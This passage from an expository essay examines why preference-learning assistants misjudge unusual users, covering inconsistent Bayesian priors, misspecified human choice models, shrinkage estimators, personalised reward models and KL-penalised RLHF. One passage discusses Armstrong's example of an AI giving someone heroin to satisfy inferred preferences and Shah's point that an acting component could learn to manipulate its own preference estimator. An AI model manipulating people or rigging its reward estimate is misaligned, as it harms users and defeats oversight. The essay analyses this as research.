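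Kleijn retells a simpler construction from a later paper by Freedman. Half of the prior probability goes to a single wrong hypothesis, here the one with the short stays. The other half is spread over hypotheses that each assign zero probability to at least one length of stay. Some of these are excellent approximations. One might match the traveller in every respect except that it rules out stays of exactly 30 days, which this traveller makes about once in 17,000 trips. Such hypotheses exist arbitrarily close to the truth, so the prior seems to exclude nothing. But the first 30-day stay permanently reduces that hypothesis's probability to zero. The traveller eventually makes a stay of every length, which eliminates the other good approximations in the same way. If Freedman's weights are right, only the wrong hypothesis survives, because it assigns a positive probability to every length of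 stay.

Those weights have to be extremely small. A good approximation predicts each trip better than the wrong hypothesis by about 2.2 nats on average. For the wrong hypothesis to be ahead after 100 trips, all the good approximations not yet refuted must have started with a combined probability below about 10⁻⁹⁵. Each time the evidence refutes one of these approximations, those that remain have far lower prior probabilities, and this disadvantage grows faster than the evidence can offset it.

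This prior fails Schwartz's condition because it gives no probability to hypotheses within a small KL divergence of the truth. A hypothesis that rules out something the user occasionally does is at an infinite KL divergence from the truth, even if its probabilities differ from the true ones by less than one in 10,000.

Diaconis and Freedman report the usual reaction of Bayesian statisticians: "Oh, nobody would ever use a prior like that." They answered with priors closer to normal practice. *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* (Freedman and Diaconis, 1983) shows that adding a lump of probability on one particular distribution can make a prior inconsistent, even if the original prior was consistent for every distribution on the whole numbers. This is uncomfortable because a designer might well take a broad prior and add extra weight for one typical profile. In their example,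 however, that profile has to give unusually high probability to extreme outcomes.

Diaconis and Freedman's 1986 example concerns an ordinary measurement problem, such as estimating a traveller's preferred departure time from bookings scattered symmetrically around it, when the shape of the scatter is unknown. Suppose an assistant uses a Dirichlet prior for the shape, which is a standard choice, and centres it on the Cauchy curve, which has very heavy tails. Diaconis and Freedman proved that for some scatters with three peaks, the highest at the true time, the assistant's estimate never settles. With many bookings, the estimate is about equally likely to be close to a fixed time that is too late or to one that is too early by the same amount. The average of the bookings would have given the right answer.

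They explain the failure with a scatter that takes only two values. If half the bookings are 2 units late and half are 2 units early, the Cauchy curve fits best when centered about 1.73 units from the true time, on either side. One group is then almost exactly at the center, and the other group consists of outliers, which reduce the fit only a little because the curve has heavy tails. When the curve is centered at the true time, every booking is moderately unusual.

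### Whether human values are like this

These examples need infinitely many unknown quantities, so that the learner sees only a finite part of what it must judge and relies on the prior for the rest. Freedman attributes the failures to priors with "a serious prejudice about the shape of the tails". In smooth problems with finitely many unknowns, the data eventually determine all of them, and a positive prior density near the truth is enough for the learner to converge to it. The flight task is such a problem, with four weights and a softmax choice model.

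Open-ended human values resemble the infinite case in that nobody can list everything people may care about, and after any number of choices an assistant will still meet situations unlike those it has seen. A very large finite problem can come close to this in practice. *AssistanceZero* has a finite list of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so Doob's theorem covers every goal with a positive probability. But if all the goals were equally probable, an assistant that learned only from choices between two options would need at least 1,329 choices to identify one, even from a user who never made a mistake. Diaconis and Freedman expected their infinite examples to have counterparts in large finite problems, where the data might overcome the prior very slowly, but they offered this only as an opinion because they found the finite case hard to quantify.

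It seems very unlikely that anyone would choose a prior like Freedman's original one by accident, because its probabilities must shrink so fast. The departure-time example is more troubling because it uses standard ingredients, but it also needs a scatter with a special shape. Diaconis and Freedman argue that the estimate is consistent whenever the scatter rises to a single peak and then falls, in a suitably strong sense.

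Designers can avoid the infinite case by giving an assistant a short list of features, but any value the list cannot express then has a prior probability of exactly zero. For example, a traveller may choose flights that stop in Lisbon because her sister lives there. An assistant that considers only departure time, duration, stops and price cannot represent that reason. It settles on the best explanation available to it, that she likes changing planes, and offers her a connection through Frankfurt.

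## Unusual choices read as mistakes

In the calculations so far, the assistant knew in advance how reliably people choose. A real assistant has to learn that too, which gives it a second way to explain a surprising choice. Someone who books an eleven-hour flight when a seven-hour one was available may like long flights, or may have booked carelessly. An assistant that considers carelessness much more common than a liking for long flights will attribute the booking to carelessness and learn almost nothing from it about what the user wants.

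### Three explanations for a long flight

Suppose the assistant considers three kinds of user. Typical, accurate users want short flights and pick the long one 10% of the time. Typical, random users also want short flights, but are so inattentive that they pick the long one 50% of the time. Unusual, accurate users want long flights and pick them 90% of the time. The prior probabilities are 0.949, 0.05 and 0.001, in that order. In the table, the user picks the long flight every time.

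| Long picks so far | Typical and accurate | Typical and random | Unusual and accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 79% | 21% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 42% | 55% | 4% |
| 4 | 2% | 81% | 17% |
| 6 | under 0.1% | 59% | 40% |
| 7 | under 0.1% | 45% | 55% |

After two choices, the assistant switches to the "random" hypothesis, that the user wants short flights but keeps failing to book them, so it continues to recommend short ones. It needs seven choices to recognise that the user is unusual, compared with four without the "random" hypothesis. Each long pick adds 2.2 nats of evidence for "unusual" over "typical and accurate", but only ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59 nats over "random", which started out 50 times as probable as "unusual".

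The assistant never recognises a user who picks the long flight 60% of the time. For that user, each choice favours "random" over "unusual" by an average of

0.6 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.29 nats

A run of long flights can briefly put "unusual" ahead. But none of the three hypotheses predicts that the user will pick long flights 60% of the time, so by Berk's theorem the posterior settles on the nearest one, which is "random". Without "random", the assistant would recognise the user once they had picked four more long flights than short ones, which takes 20 choices on average. The designer added "random" to make the assistant's model of people more realistic, but it prevents the assistant from ever settling on "unusual".

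If a user picks the long flight less often than a threshold of 73%, the "random" hypothesis eventually becomes more probable than the "unusual" one, whatever nonzero priors the two started with. Real people can easily fall below this threshold. For ChatGPT users who had called one answer only "slightly" better than another, the implied figure is about 71%.

A designer can fix the problem in this example by adding a hypothesis that the user likes long flights but picks them only 60% of the time. If one in twenty of the users who like long flights is like this, the new hypothesis has a prior of 0.00005. The assistant then needs about 340 choices to judge it more likely than "random", because 60% and 50% are hard to tell apart.

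*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes a similar failure. Its invented user, Alice, has nine days to write a paper and starts on the last day. One learner assumes that she plans optimally apart from random noise, and it estimates both the amount of noise and how much she values finishing. After six days of waiting, it is very confident that she does not care about the paper. When she finally writes it, the learner attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns almost to the one it would start with for anyone. A second learner, which allows for people who give extra weight to immediate effort, never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care.

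### Why more behaviour does not settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that, without further assumptions, no amount of observation can separate what people want from the mistakes they make. The paper describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's skills and biases. (The softmax formula is one possible planner.) A pair fits the person if p(R) = π, where the policy π is what the person would do in every situation.

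Suppose the assistant already knows π, so that further observation has nothing to add. For any reward function at all, some planner fits: the one that produces π whatever reward function it receives. In terms of probability, the assistant needs

P(π | R) = sum over planners p of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

and this has no value until someone supplies P(p), the prior over ways of being irrational. The potential cost is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the greatest loss possible.

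In an earlier essay, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong illustrates the problem with a simple agent. It presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then it presses another button. The agent may always have wanted to press the first button, in which case the switch overrides its wishes, like coercive brain surgery. It may always have wanted to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from a social obligation. Or the switch may change what it enjoys. Even someone who has read the agent's entire program cannot tell which explanation is right.

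Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. They then construct absurd pairs, each combining an account of what the person wants with an account of how they act on it. In one, the person wants nothing and merely happens to behave this way. In another, the person's only wish is to do exactly what they do. A program that computes the person's behavior, π, needs only a short addition to produce either pair. Any pair that fits can also be used to compute π, so the shortest programs for the absurd pairs are at most slightly longer than the one for the simplest pair that fits.

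Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds very little complexity. In the flight task, a user with weight +1 on duration and b = 2 picks the long flight 88% of the time. A user with weight −1 and b = −2 picks it equally often, despite disliking long flights, because a negative b makes the user favor the worse option. Designers who use the softmax model rule out this second reading only by assuming that b is positive.

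The weaker part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is their conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, which they also need in order to conclude that a preference for simplicity misleads the learner. They point out that a full account of human bias would have to explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers seem to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But if the brain really does contain something like goals and planning, a sensible pair could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour. The conjecture may therefore be false. The reversed pair is a problem either way, because it is only two minus signs longer than the sensible pair, and observing more behaviour doesn't increase that difference.

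Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must add "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational, but they do not share all of them. The paper cites a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. An assistant built on one group's assumptions could treat another group's considered choices as errors.

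### The prior or the update rule

A common proposal is to give an AI a prior over human preferences and let it update. In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Armstrong later drew the stronger conclusion that such a prior is of little use, and that the rule for updating it "contains almost the entirety of the problem". The rule has to link behaviour to preferences, for example by assuming that people know their own reward function and pursue it with some noise. Under that assumption, an AI could give someone heroin, observe that they ask for more, and count this as satisfying their preferences. Assuming that people are biased and know their values imperfectly would be more accurate, but is too vague to compute with. Armstrong thinks the AI needs a joint prior over values and behaviour, which amounts to the normative assumptions again.

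Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the same thread that the heroin case depends on how designers build the system. If one part estimates preferences by a fixed rule and a more capable part acts to maximise the estimate, the second part will learn to manipulate the first. In an assistance game, a single system both estimates preferences and acts, maximising the reward it expects under its prior. It cannot expect to gain by steering its own beliefs, because under Bayes' rule the average of its possible later beliefs equals its present one. It might still give someone heroin to find out whether they like it, and draw the wrong conclusion, but it would not do so to rig the answer. Armstrong was not persuaded, and said the AI would not regard any of this as rigging.

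Shah's reply is convincing about deliberate rigging, but it doesn't resolve the difficulty for unusual users. Shah accepts that an assistance game must assume some connection between rewards and behaviour, and that an assistant that assumes the wrong one will learn the wrong preferences.

In the three-hypothesis example, Armstrong is right about the user who always picks long flights but overstates the case for the user who picks them 60% of the time. Raising the prior on "unusual" from 0.001 to 0.01, at the expense of "typical and accurate", cuts the first user's wait from seven choices to three. It doesn't help the second user, for whom the assistant needs a different account of how values produce choices.

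### How accurate the choice model has to be

No choice model will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the inferred values. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found that both can happen when a learner picks the single reward function that makes the observed behaviour most probable.

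Hong and colleagues' worst-case theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of observations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in KL divergence, but for whom the learner's squared error exceeds half its maximum. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. In their illustration, people with one extreme set of values are a billion times more drawn to a narrow range around the single observed action. If the range is narrow enough, this barely affects their overall behaviour but completely changes what the observation means. They consider such a person unlikely to exist.

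They also proved that the error is limited when the model's log probability of each action, as a function of the person's values, curves downward everywhere by at least some amount c. In that case, the average squared error in the inferred values is at most 2/c times the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model. The curvature condition roughly means that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding.

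The size of c depends on which choices the assistant sees. In the flight task with b = 2, weights between −1 and 1, and flights at opposite ends of the duration scale, c is about 0.42. A model error of 0.02 nats per choice can then shift the estimated weight by about 0.3. If the flights differ by only a fifth of the scale, c is about 0.04 and the same error can shift the estimate by about 1, enough to make a user who loves long flights look indifferent.

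The worst case did not appear in Hong and colleagues' experiments. In small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft, they simulated people who were shortsighted, misjudged the physics or were still learning. The error in the inferred reward grew as the simulated people departed further from the assumed model, without sudden jumps. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The error in the inferred goal shrank as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-optimal play toward how these people played.

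This is good evidence that people's ordinary mistakes are not the adversarial kind, but weaker evidence about unusual users. The learner had to infer a single number in each task, and the researchers pooled the ten players into one average policy, so they did not test what happens to a player whose mistakes differ from everyone else's.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard choice models tolerate when the learner has unlimited data. A learner using the softmax model with the wrong value of b still ranks all possible courses of action correctly. If the learner only has to identify the best course of action, the softmax model works for anyone who takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes. The model that assumes people always choose optimally tolerates no errors.

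This offers a solution for the user who picks the long flight 60% of the time. If the assistant drops the "random" category, fixes b at 2 and allows every weight from −1 to 1, it will eventually estimate this user's weight on duration at about +0.2. The estimate may understate how strongly the user prefers long flights, but its sign is right and so are the recommendations. This approach fails for a user who usually takes whichever flight is listed first, because the flight they choose most often is not the one they like best.

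Skalse and Abate also consider a learner with a prior. Suppose the true reward function belongs to a set of "likely" ones with probability 1 − δ, and the learner always picks from that set when it can. Then a choice model that is robust within the set gives a good answer with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee does not cover unusual users, whose reward functions fall outside the set.

Skalse and Abate's negative results concern choices with later consequences, such as saving money or starting a course of treatment. None of the standard models of how people choose is robust to a wrong discount rate (how much less people value a reward for each step they must wait) or to wrong assumptions about what actions lead to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that even a tiny error in either can have large effects.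 The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all courses of action the same way. If the discount rate is wrong by any amount, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which the two reward functions are almost unrelated.

A reward function can contain a large bonus for reaching a situation and an equally large penalty for leaving it. At the true discount rate the two cancel, so they don't affect behaviour. But if the assumed rate is off by 0.01 and the bonus is 10,000, about 100 is left over at each step, which can outweigh everything the person cares about.

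Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by squared distance, since two reward functions can be very close by that measure and still rank everything in opposite orders. They also object that Hong and colleagues never established whether the curvature condition normally holds. Both points are fair, but Skalse and Abate's own theorems describe what a learner cannot guarantee, not what usually happens, and the theorems rely on reward functions with huge cancelling terms. Skalse and Abate suggest that a designer might avoid some of these results by excluding such functions, as long as the true reward function is not excluded too.

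Other researchers try to learn the choice model instead of assuming it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a system on tasks where the person's reward is already known, so that it learns which behaviour goes with which reward. The known rewards replace the normative assumptions, although the system may still misread someone whose mistakes are unlike any in the training tasks. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. When a traveller is still finding out which flights suit them, their early choices are weak evidence of what they will want later.

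### Options the user never had

An assistant can also misread a choice because it is wrong about the user's alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes they also saw a cheaper, larger packet concludes that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

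Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors into five classes, according to how the options the robot assumes overlap with the person's real options and whether the best option was really available to the person. They tested each class 24 times in simulated grid worlds where a person shows a robot a route past lava. The median loss from the error was zero in every class. In one class, however, a few disastrous cases (the largest loss was 24.7) raised the average loss to 2.06, about nine times that of the next worst class. In this class, the person lacks the best route and has some routes the robot does not know about. The route they choose can then be the worst of all those the robot considers, so the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants. For example, a person who had only bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava appeared to be seeking lava.

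Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err toward assuming too many options, which makes this reversal less likely. In their tests, assuming extra options even helped slightly on average when the person's best option was available. The advice is less safe when the best option is unavailable, as with the peanuts. They also acknowledge that they mostly drew the sets of options at random, which is not how people overlook things.

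An error of this kind can make a consistent traveller look careless. Suppose a user picks the long flight 90% of the time when it is available, but on a third of their bookings it has sold out and the assistant does not know. The assistant sees them take the long flight on 60% of bookings. Given the three hypotheses above, it becomes certain that they want short flights and choose at random. It could prevent this by recording which flights were on sale, though it would still not know which ones the user had noticed.

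## Estimating one user from the average of others

An assistant that has seen a user make only a few choices, some of them careless, can improve its guess about that user by looking at what other people chose. The standard method, shrinkage, pulls each estimate toward the group average. The same pull made an assistant with a bell-curve prior slow to learn about the user at 4. A theorem shows that shrinkage lowers the total error across a group of people, but not that it improves the estimate for any one person.

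### A theorem about totals

Let x be the average of one user's observations, and v the variance of the noise in that average. Let M be the mean of all users' true values, and A their variance. Then

estimate = M + B × (x − M), with B = A / (A + v)

When users differ greatly from one another, or the assistant has a long record of this user, B is close to 1 and the estimate stays near the user's own average, x. When A equals v, the estimate is halfway between x and the average for all users.

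The assistant can estimate M and A from the group itself. Willard James and Charles Stein proved that, for four or more people with equally noisy records and bell-curve noise, estimates of this kind have a lower expected total squared error than each person's own average. Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, calls this the most striking result in statistical theory since the Second World War. The result holds whatever the true values are, even if they are unrelated to one another and do not follow a bell curve.

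Individual errors behave differently from the total. For a user whose true value lies at distance d from M, the expected squared error with a fixed B is

B² × v + (1 − B)² × d²

compared with v for the user's own average. In the earlier example, A is 1 and v falls to 1 after 16 observations, so B is one half. Shrinkage then cuts the expected error for a user at 0 from 1 to 0.25, but raises it for a user at 4 from 1 to 4.25. Everyone more than about 1.7 from the mean loses. If true values really follow the bell curve, about 8% of users are that far out, and the average error across all users still falls by half.

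### Roberto Clemente's batting average

The usual example comes from baseball. Early in the 1970 season, 18 major-league players had each batted 45 times, and statisticians tried to predict their batting averages (the share of at-bats that produce a hit) for the rest of the season. Roberto Clemente had the best early average, .400, with 18 hits. The average across all 18 players was .265.

Pericchi and Pérez (2011), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, work through the case. If all 18 players had been equally good, their squared deviations from the mean would have added up to about 17 times the noise variance. The actual total was about 19 times, so luck could explain nearly all the differences between players. The James-Stein formula therefore moves every player's average about 79% of the way to the mean. It predicts .290 for Clemente, who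 went on to hit .346.

The method worked very well for the group, with a mean squared error 29% of that from projecting the early averages forward. Efron nevertheless takes Clemente as a warning that total error can be low even when predictions are poor for people who really are unusual. Pericchi and Pérez trace the problem to the fixed proportion, which moves an exceptional player's estimate toward the average by the same percentage as an ordinary player's. A wider bell curve would not solve this, because it would weaken the pull on everyone, including players who had merely been lucky.

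Pooling hurt the prediction for Clemente less than the story suggests, however. His early average was 54 points (thousandths) above his later one, and the shrunken prediction was 56 points below it, so pooling was only slightly worse for him than ignoring the other players. But it improved the predictions for most of them, and not for him.

### Limiting the pull

In 1972, Efron and Carl Morris proposed "limited translation" estimators, which shrink each estimate toward the mean but never by more than a set amount. A designer can get much the same effect by changing the shape of the prior. If f is the probability density of the observations under the prior, a formula that Efron gives for v = 1 becomes

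estimate = x + v × f′(x) / f(x)

The size of the pull is therefore v times the steepness of the logarithm of f at x. For a bell curve, this steepness grows in proportion to the distance from the centre, so the pull has no upper limit. The logarithm of a double exponential prior falls at a constant rate, so the pull levels off, as in limited translation. A Cauchy prior has even heavier tails, so the pull shrinks toward zero far from the centre.

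The table shows the pull when A and v are both 1. The double exponential has the same quartiles as the bell curve. The last column uses a formula from *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the effects of product changes tested at Meta. The formula gives each experiment its own prior variance, here (x² + 1)/4, so a more extreme result gets a wider prior.

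| Distance of x from the centre | Bell curve | Double exponential | Meta's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.03 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 1.03 | 0.46 |

Near the average, the two heavy-tailed methods pull estimates toward it at least as strongly as the bell curve does, so ordinary users keep most of the benefit of pooling. Replacing the bell curve with the double exponential prior raises the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.30 for a user at 0, but lowers it from 4.25 to about 1.9 for a user at 4.

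Heavy tails also shorten the delays calculated earlier. The value 8 is 32 nats less probable than the value 0 under the bell curve, but only 5 nats less probable under a Cauchy curve with the same quartiles. For a user at 8, an assistant therefore reaches even odds between the two values after about 3 observations instead of 16. For a user at 4, it takes about 7 observations instead of 16.

### Who gains and who loses

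In the baseball data, a Cauchy prior predicts .314 for Clemente, and a double exponential prior predicts .304. The Cauchy prior also lowers the mean squared error over all 18 players by 5%, but the individual predictions that Pericchi and Pérez list suggest that it helps the unusual player while making the predictions worse for some others.

| Player | Early average | Bell-curve prediction | Cauchy prediction | Rest of season |
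|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .314 | .346 |
| Howard | .356 | .282 | .291 | .276 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .282 | .222 |
| Munson | .178 | .245 | .238 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .240 | .226 | .200 |

Frank Howard and Jay Johnstone had high early averages that turned out to be mostly luck, and Thurman Munson was a good hitter who started badly. The Cauchy prior gives more weight to these misleading starts. Of the 18 players, 11 get a slightly worse prediction, five get a better one and two get the same one. Clemente's improvement is larger than the whole group's, so the squared error for the other 17 players together rises by about 6%. The largest single error, Munson's, grows from 71 points to 78.

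This makes the 5% gain weak evidence that heavy tails improve predictions in general. Another model in the same comparison, a Cauchy prior whose width is also estimated, lowers the total error by 7%, the most of any model tested. But it predicts only .291 for Clemente, the player who motivated these models, which is almost no improvement.

Some error of this kind is unavoidable because, after 45 at-bats, a high average from luck looks the same as a high average from talent. Any rule that trusts Clemente's record more will also trust Johnstone's more. An assistant faces the same problem when a new user's first few choices are strange. If it gives those choices more weight, it will learn unusual users' values sooner, but it will also misjudge users who chose carelessly more often.

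The right balance depends partly on which users it matters most to estimate accurately. Pericchi and Pérez show that a designer can keep the bell-curve prior and still get exactly the Cauchy estimate by giving more weight to errors about people far from the mean. The estimate depends only on the product of the prior and this weight, so a designer might choose a heavy-tailed prior either because they believe unusual users are fairly common or because mistakes about those users do more harm.

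### Whose average, and how much of it

Shrinkage also depends on which people the designer puts in the group. The estimate for Clemente would have been more accurate in a group of star hitters. Efron illustrates this with brain scans of six dyslexic children and six others. A standard test run on the whole brain found 198 points where the two groups differed. Run separately on each half, it found 281 in the front and none in the back. An assistant could likewise compare users only with others of the same age or country, at the risk of stereotyping them.

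In *Individual Shrinkage for Random Effects* (Giacomini, Lee and Sarpietro, 2026), the group supplies only the mean, and each person's own history determines how strong the pull is. The paper calls the usual uniform pull a "tyranny of the majority", because it causes large errors for outliers. It proposes giving a person's own average the weight

W = 1 − 1/√(z + 1)

where z is the largest squared deviation from the common mean in the person's record, divided by an estimate of the noise in the person's average. That estimate comes from how much successive observations differ. Suppose the common mean is 0 and an assistant has two observations per user. A user with 4 and 4.5 gets a weight of 0.94 on their own average, and a user with 4 and −1 gets 0.47. The method thus trusts people who are consistently unusual. With so short a record, though, two observations can easily agree by chance.

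In simulations by Giacomini and colleagues, James-Stein had a lower average error than individual weights when true values followed a bell curve, and a higher one when the tails were heavy. The differences were all below 0.03, while the average squared error of these forecasts cannot be less than 1. In one real dataset on how often 72 large American employers contacted male and female applicants, James-Stein did worse on average (0.00312) than each firm's own history (0.00297), and individual weights did slightly better than both (0.00294). James-Stein's worse result doesn't contradict the James-Stein theorem, which assumes that all records are equally noisy.

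### Reward models that know who is asking

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train a reward model, which learns to score new answers from people's comparisons of earlier ones. Reward models usually don't take into account who made each comparison. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. A model that always gives the majority's answer gives 49% of users the answer they like less.

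Averages fit even fewer people when several preferences are involved. If 60% of people share the majority view on each of three unrelated preferences, such as response length, formality and directness, only 22% share it on all three. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training on averages serves a user who may not exist. On this view, personalisation would help people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off.

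One way to personalise a reward model is variational preference learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. A network called an encoder reads a few of a user's comparisons and produces a probability distribution q over a list of numbers z that describes the user. The reward model then scores answers using z. Training maximises

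average log-probability of the user's choices given z − KL divergence of q from a shared prior

The second term is a form of shrinkage, because it penalizes descriptions of a user that are improbable under the prior. If the prior is a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centring a user's distribution at distance d from the prior's centre adds a penalty of d²/2 nats, which is 8 nats at a distance of 4. Training can reduce this penalty by moving a whole kind of user closer to the centre, but doing so barely lowers the total loss if that kind is rare in the training data.

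The method worked well in Poddar and colleagues' own tests. On comparisons where one simulated user cared about helpfulness and another about honesty, a standard reward model was right about 50% of the time and theirs about 75%. With four such users, the standard model was right 53% of the time and theirs 61%. These tests had only a few kinds of user, and the reported averages do not show how well the method works for a rare kind.

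Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *PAFO*. In their version of the Personal-LLM dataset, 100 simulated users judge answers by weighted combinations of ten existing reward models. They drew the weights so that nearly all of each user's weight falls on one model, which means there are at most about ten kinds of user. They then measured how often the other users agreed with each user's preferences, and called the 15% of users with the least agreement the minority.

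| Method | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 57% | 88% | 83% |
| Variational preference learning | 50% | 87% | 81% |
| Group preference optimization | 34% | 89% | 81% |
| Learned code for each user (P-RLHF) | 70% | 89% | 86% |
| P-RLHF with extra weight on the minority | 73% | 90% | 88% |
| PAFO | 75% | 91% | 89% |

Group preference optimization, which trains a network to predict a user's preferences from a few examples, did much worse than a coin toss for minority users. It and variational preference learning both did worse for these users than a reward model without personalisation. This counts against Gârbacea's hope that personalisation helps minorities by itself. Zhao and colleagues blame the training objective, which adds up errors over the whole dataset and so rewards a model mainly for learning common preferences.

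The paper's own method, PAFO, has three steps. It first trains a general reward model on everyone's comparisons. It then continues training a copy on the minority's comparisons alone, which produces a specialist with 87% accuracy for the minority but only 74% for the majority. Finally, it trains a copy of the specialist on everyone's comparisons again. For each comparison, this copy learns to match both the user's actual choice and the probability given by the specialist for minority users or by the general model for everyone else. The finished model needs no group labels, because it relies on the user's history and a learned code for that user.

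A second dataset had 500 simulated users, each of whom preferred one of five writing styles. Accuracy for minority users rose from 31% with one reward model for everyone to 74% with PAFO, while accuracy for majority users stayed at 79%. One minority user, who liked literary answers, preferred a rhyming answer with job-hunting advice. The model PAFO builds on assigned a 2% probability to the user choosing that answer, and PAFO assigned 66%.

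Training PAFO still requires knowing which users belong to the minority. Zhao and colleagues could calculate this for Personal-LLM because they had every simulated user's reward function, which let them determine how each user would have judged everyone else's comparisons. A developer working with real raters would have to estimate it, because most of them have judged different answers. The training and test comparisons also came from the same simulated users, so the results do not show how well PAFO would serve a new user.

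The advantage over simpler methods is also small. On 300 test comparisons from the 15 minority users in Personal-LLM, PAFO got five more right than the method that only gives minority examples extra weight. The researchers tried only weights of 1.1 to 1.3 for that method, and chose among them partly to protect majority accuracy. A larger weight might have helped the minority more.

Some methods don't use group labels. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with the same settings for every user and adjusts them using a few of that user's comparisons. During training, it gives more weight to users whose choices the adjusted model still predicts badly. These will include users with unusual values, but may also include users who answer at random, because the model predicts both badly.

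### Average accuracy and the worst-served user

The case for pooling is that it helps most people a great deal and nobody knows in advance who will be worse off. In the bell-curve example, someone who had no idea whether their values were unusual would expect shrinkage to halve the error, so it would be sensible for them to choose it. Efron's *Rejoinder* (2010) calls relying only on direct evidence an "unaffordable luxury" in large-scale analyses, but warns that evidence from others can be dangerous. Assistants are in much the same position because they have many users and only a few choices from each.

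This argument is convincing when the losses fall on different people each time. Johnstone got a poor prediction because of a lucky start, and someone else would have been lucky the next season. But a user's values do not change from one decision to the next. If a reward model predicts a user's preferences correctly 34% of the time, it will usually score the wrong answer higher for that user, however many questions they ask. Other users' gains don't compensate them, and knowing that they might have been typical doesn't help once they have noticed the pattern.

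A strict rule of protecting the worst-served user can make estimates less accurate. With a bell-curve prior, the expected error from shrinkage grows without limit as a user's values move away from the mean, so a designer who cared only about the worst possible case would not shrink at all. In the baseball data, not shrinking would have made the mean squared error three and a half times as large and increased the largest single miss, again for Munson, from 71 points to 138.

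Capping the pull toward the average is a reasonable compromise when the two aims conflict, but sometimes they don't. Zhao and colleagues learned a code for each user and gave extra weight to the minority. On Personal-LLM, this method was more accurate than a single reward model for both the minority and the majority. On the writing-style dataset, it raised minority accuracy from 31% to 73% but lowered majority accuracy from 79% to 76%. Where both groups would gain, a developer cannot justify keeping the single model by pointing to its average accuracy.

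To find such cases, developers have to measure accuracy separately for different users. Variational preference learning and group preference optimization differ by less than one percentage point in overall accuracy on Personal-LLM, but by 16 points for the minority. *P-GenRM*, which groups similar users, reports an accuracy of 65.3% over all comparisons and 65.2% when every group counts equally, so accuracy is about as high for small groups as for large ones. It still varies between groups, with a standard deviation of four points, and could be lower than these figures suggest for a user who resembles none of the groups.

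## Training penalties and update rules that hold a model near its defaults

A reward model only scores answers, so developers change what an assistant says by training the language model to produce high-scoring ones. They usually limit how far this training can move the model. For unusual users, the limit works much like a low prior probability on their values, although nobody has explicitly set a prior.

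### A penalty that works like a prior

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from a reference model, which is the language model as it was before this stage of training. Developers then search for the model that maximises

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the reference model

The second term is the KL penalty, and λ is its weight. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, without the penalty the best model would always give the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly.

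The optimum has a simple form. Let m(y) be the new model's probability of giving response y, ref(y) the reference model's probability, and r(y) the reward. The objective is the sum over all responses of m(y) × [r(y) − λ ln(m(y)/ref(y))]. Now define a target distribution

t(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = λ ln(t(y)/ref(y)) + λ ln Z. Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into

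λ ln Z − λ × KL divergence of m from t

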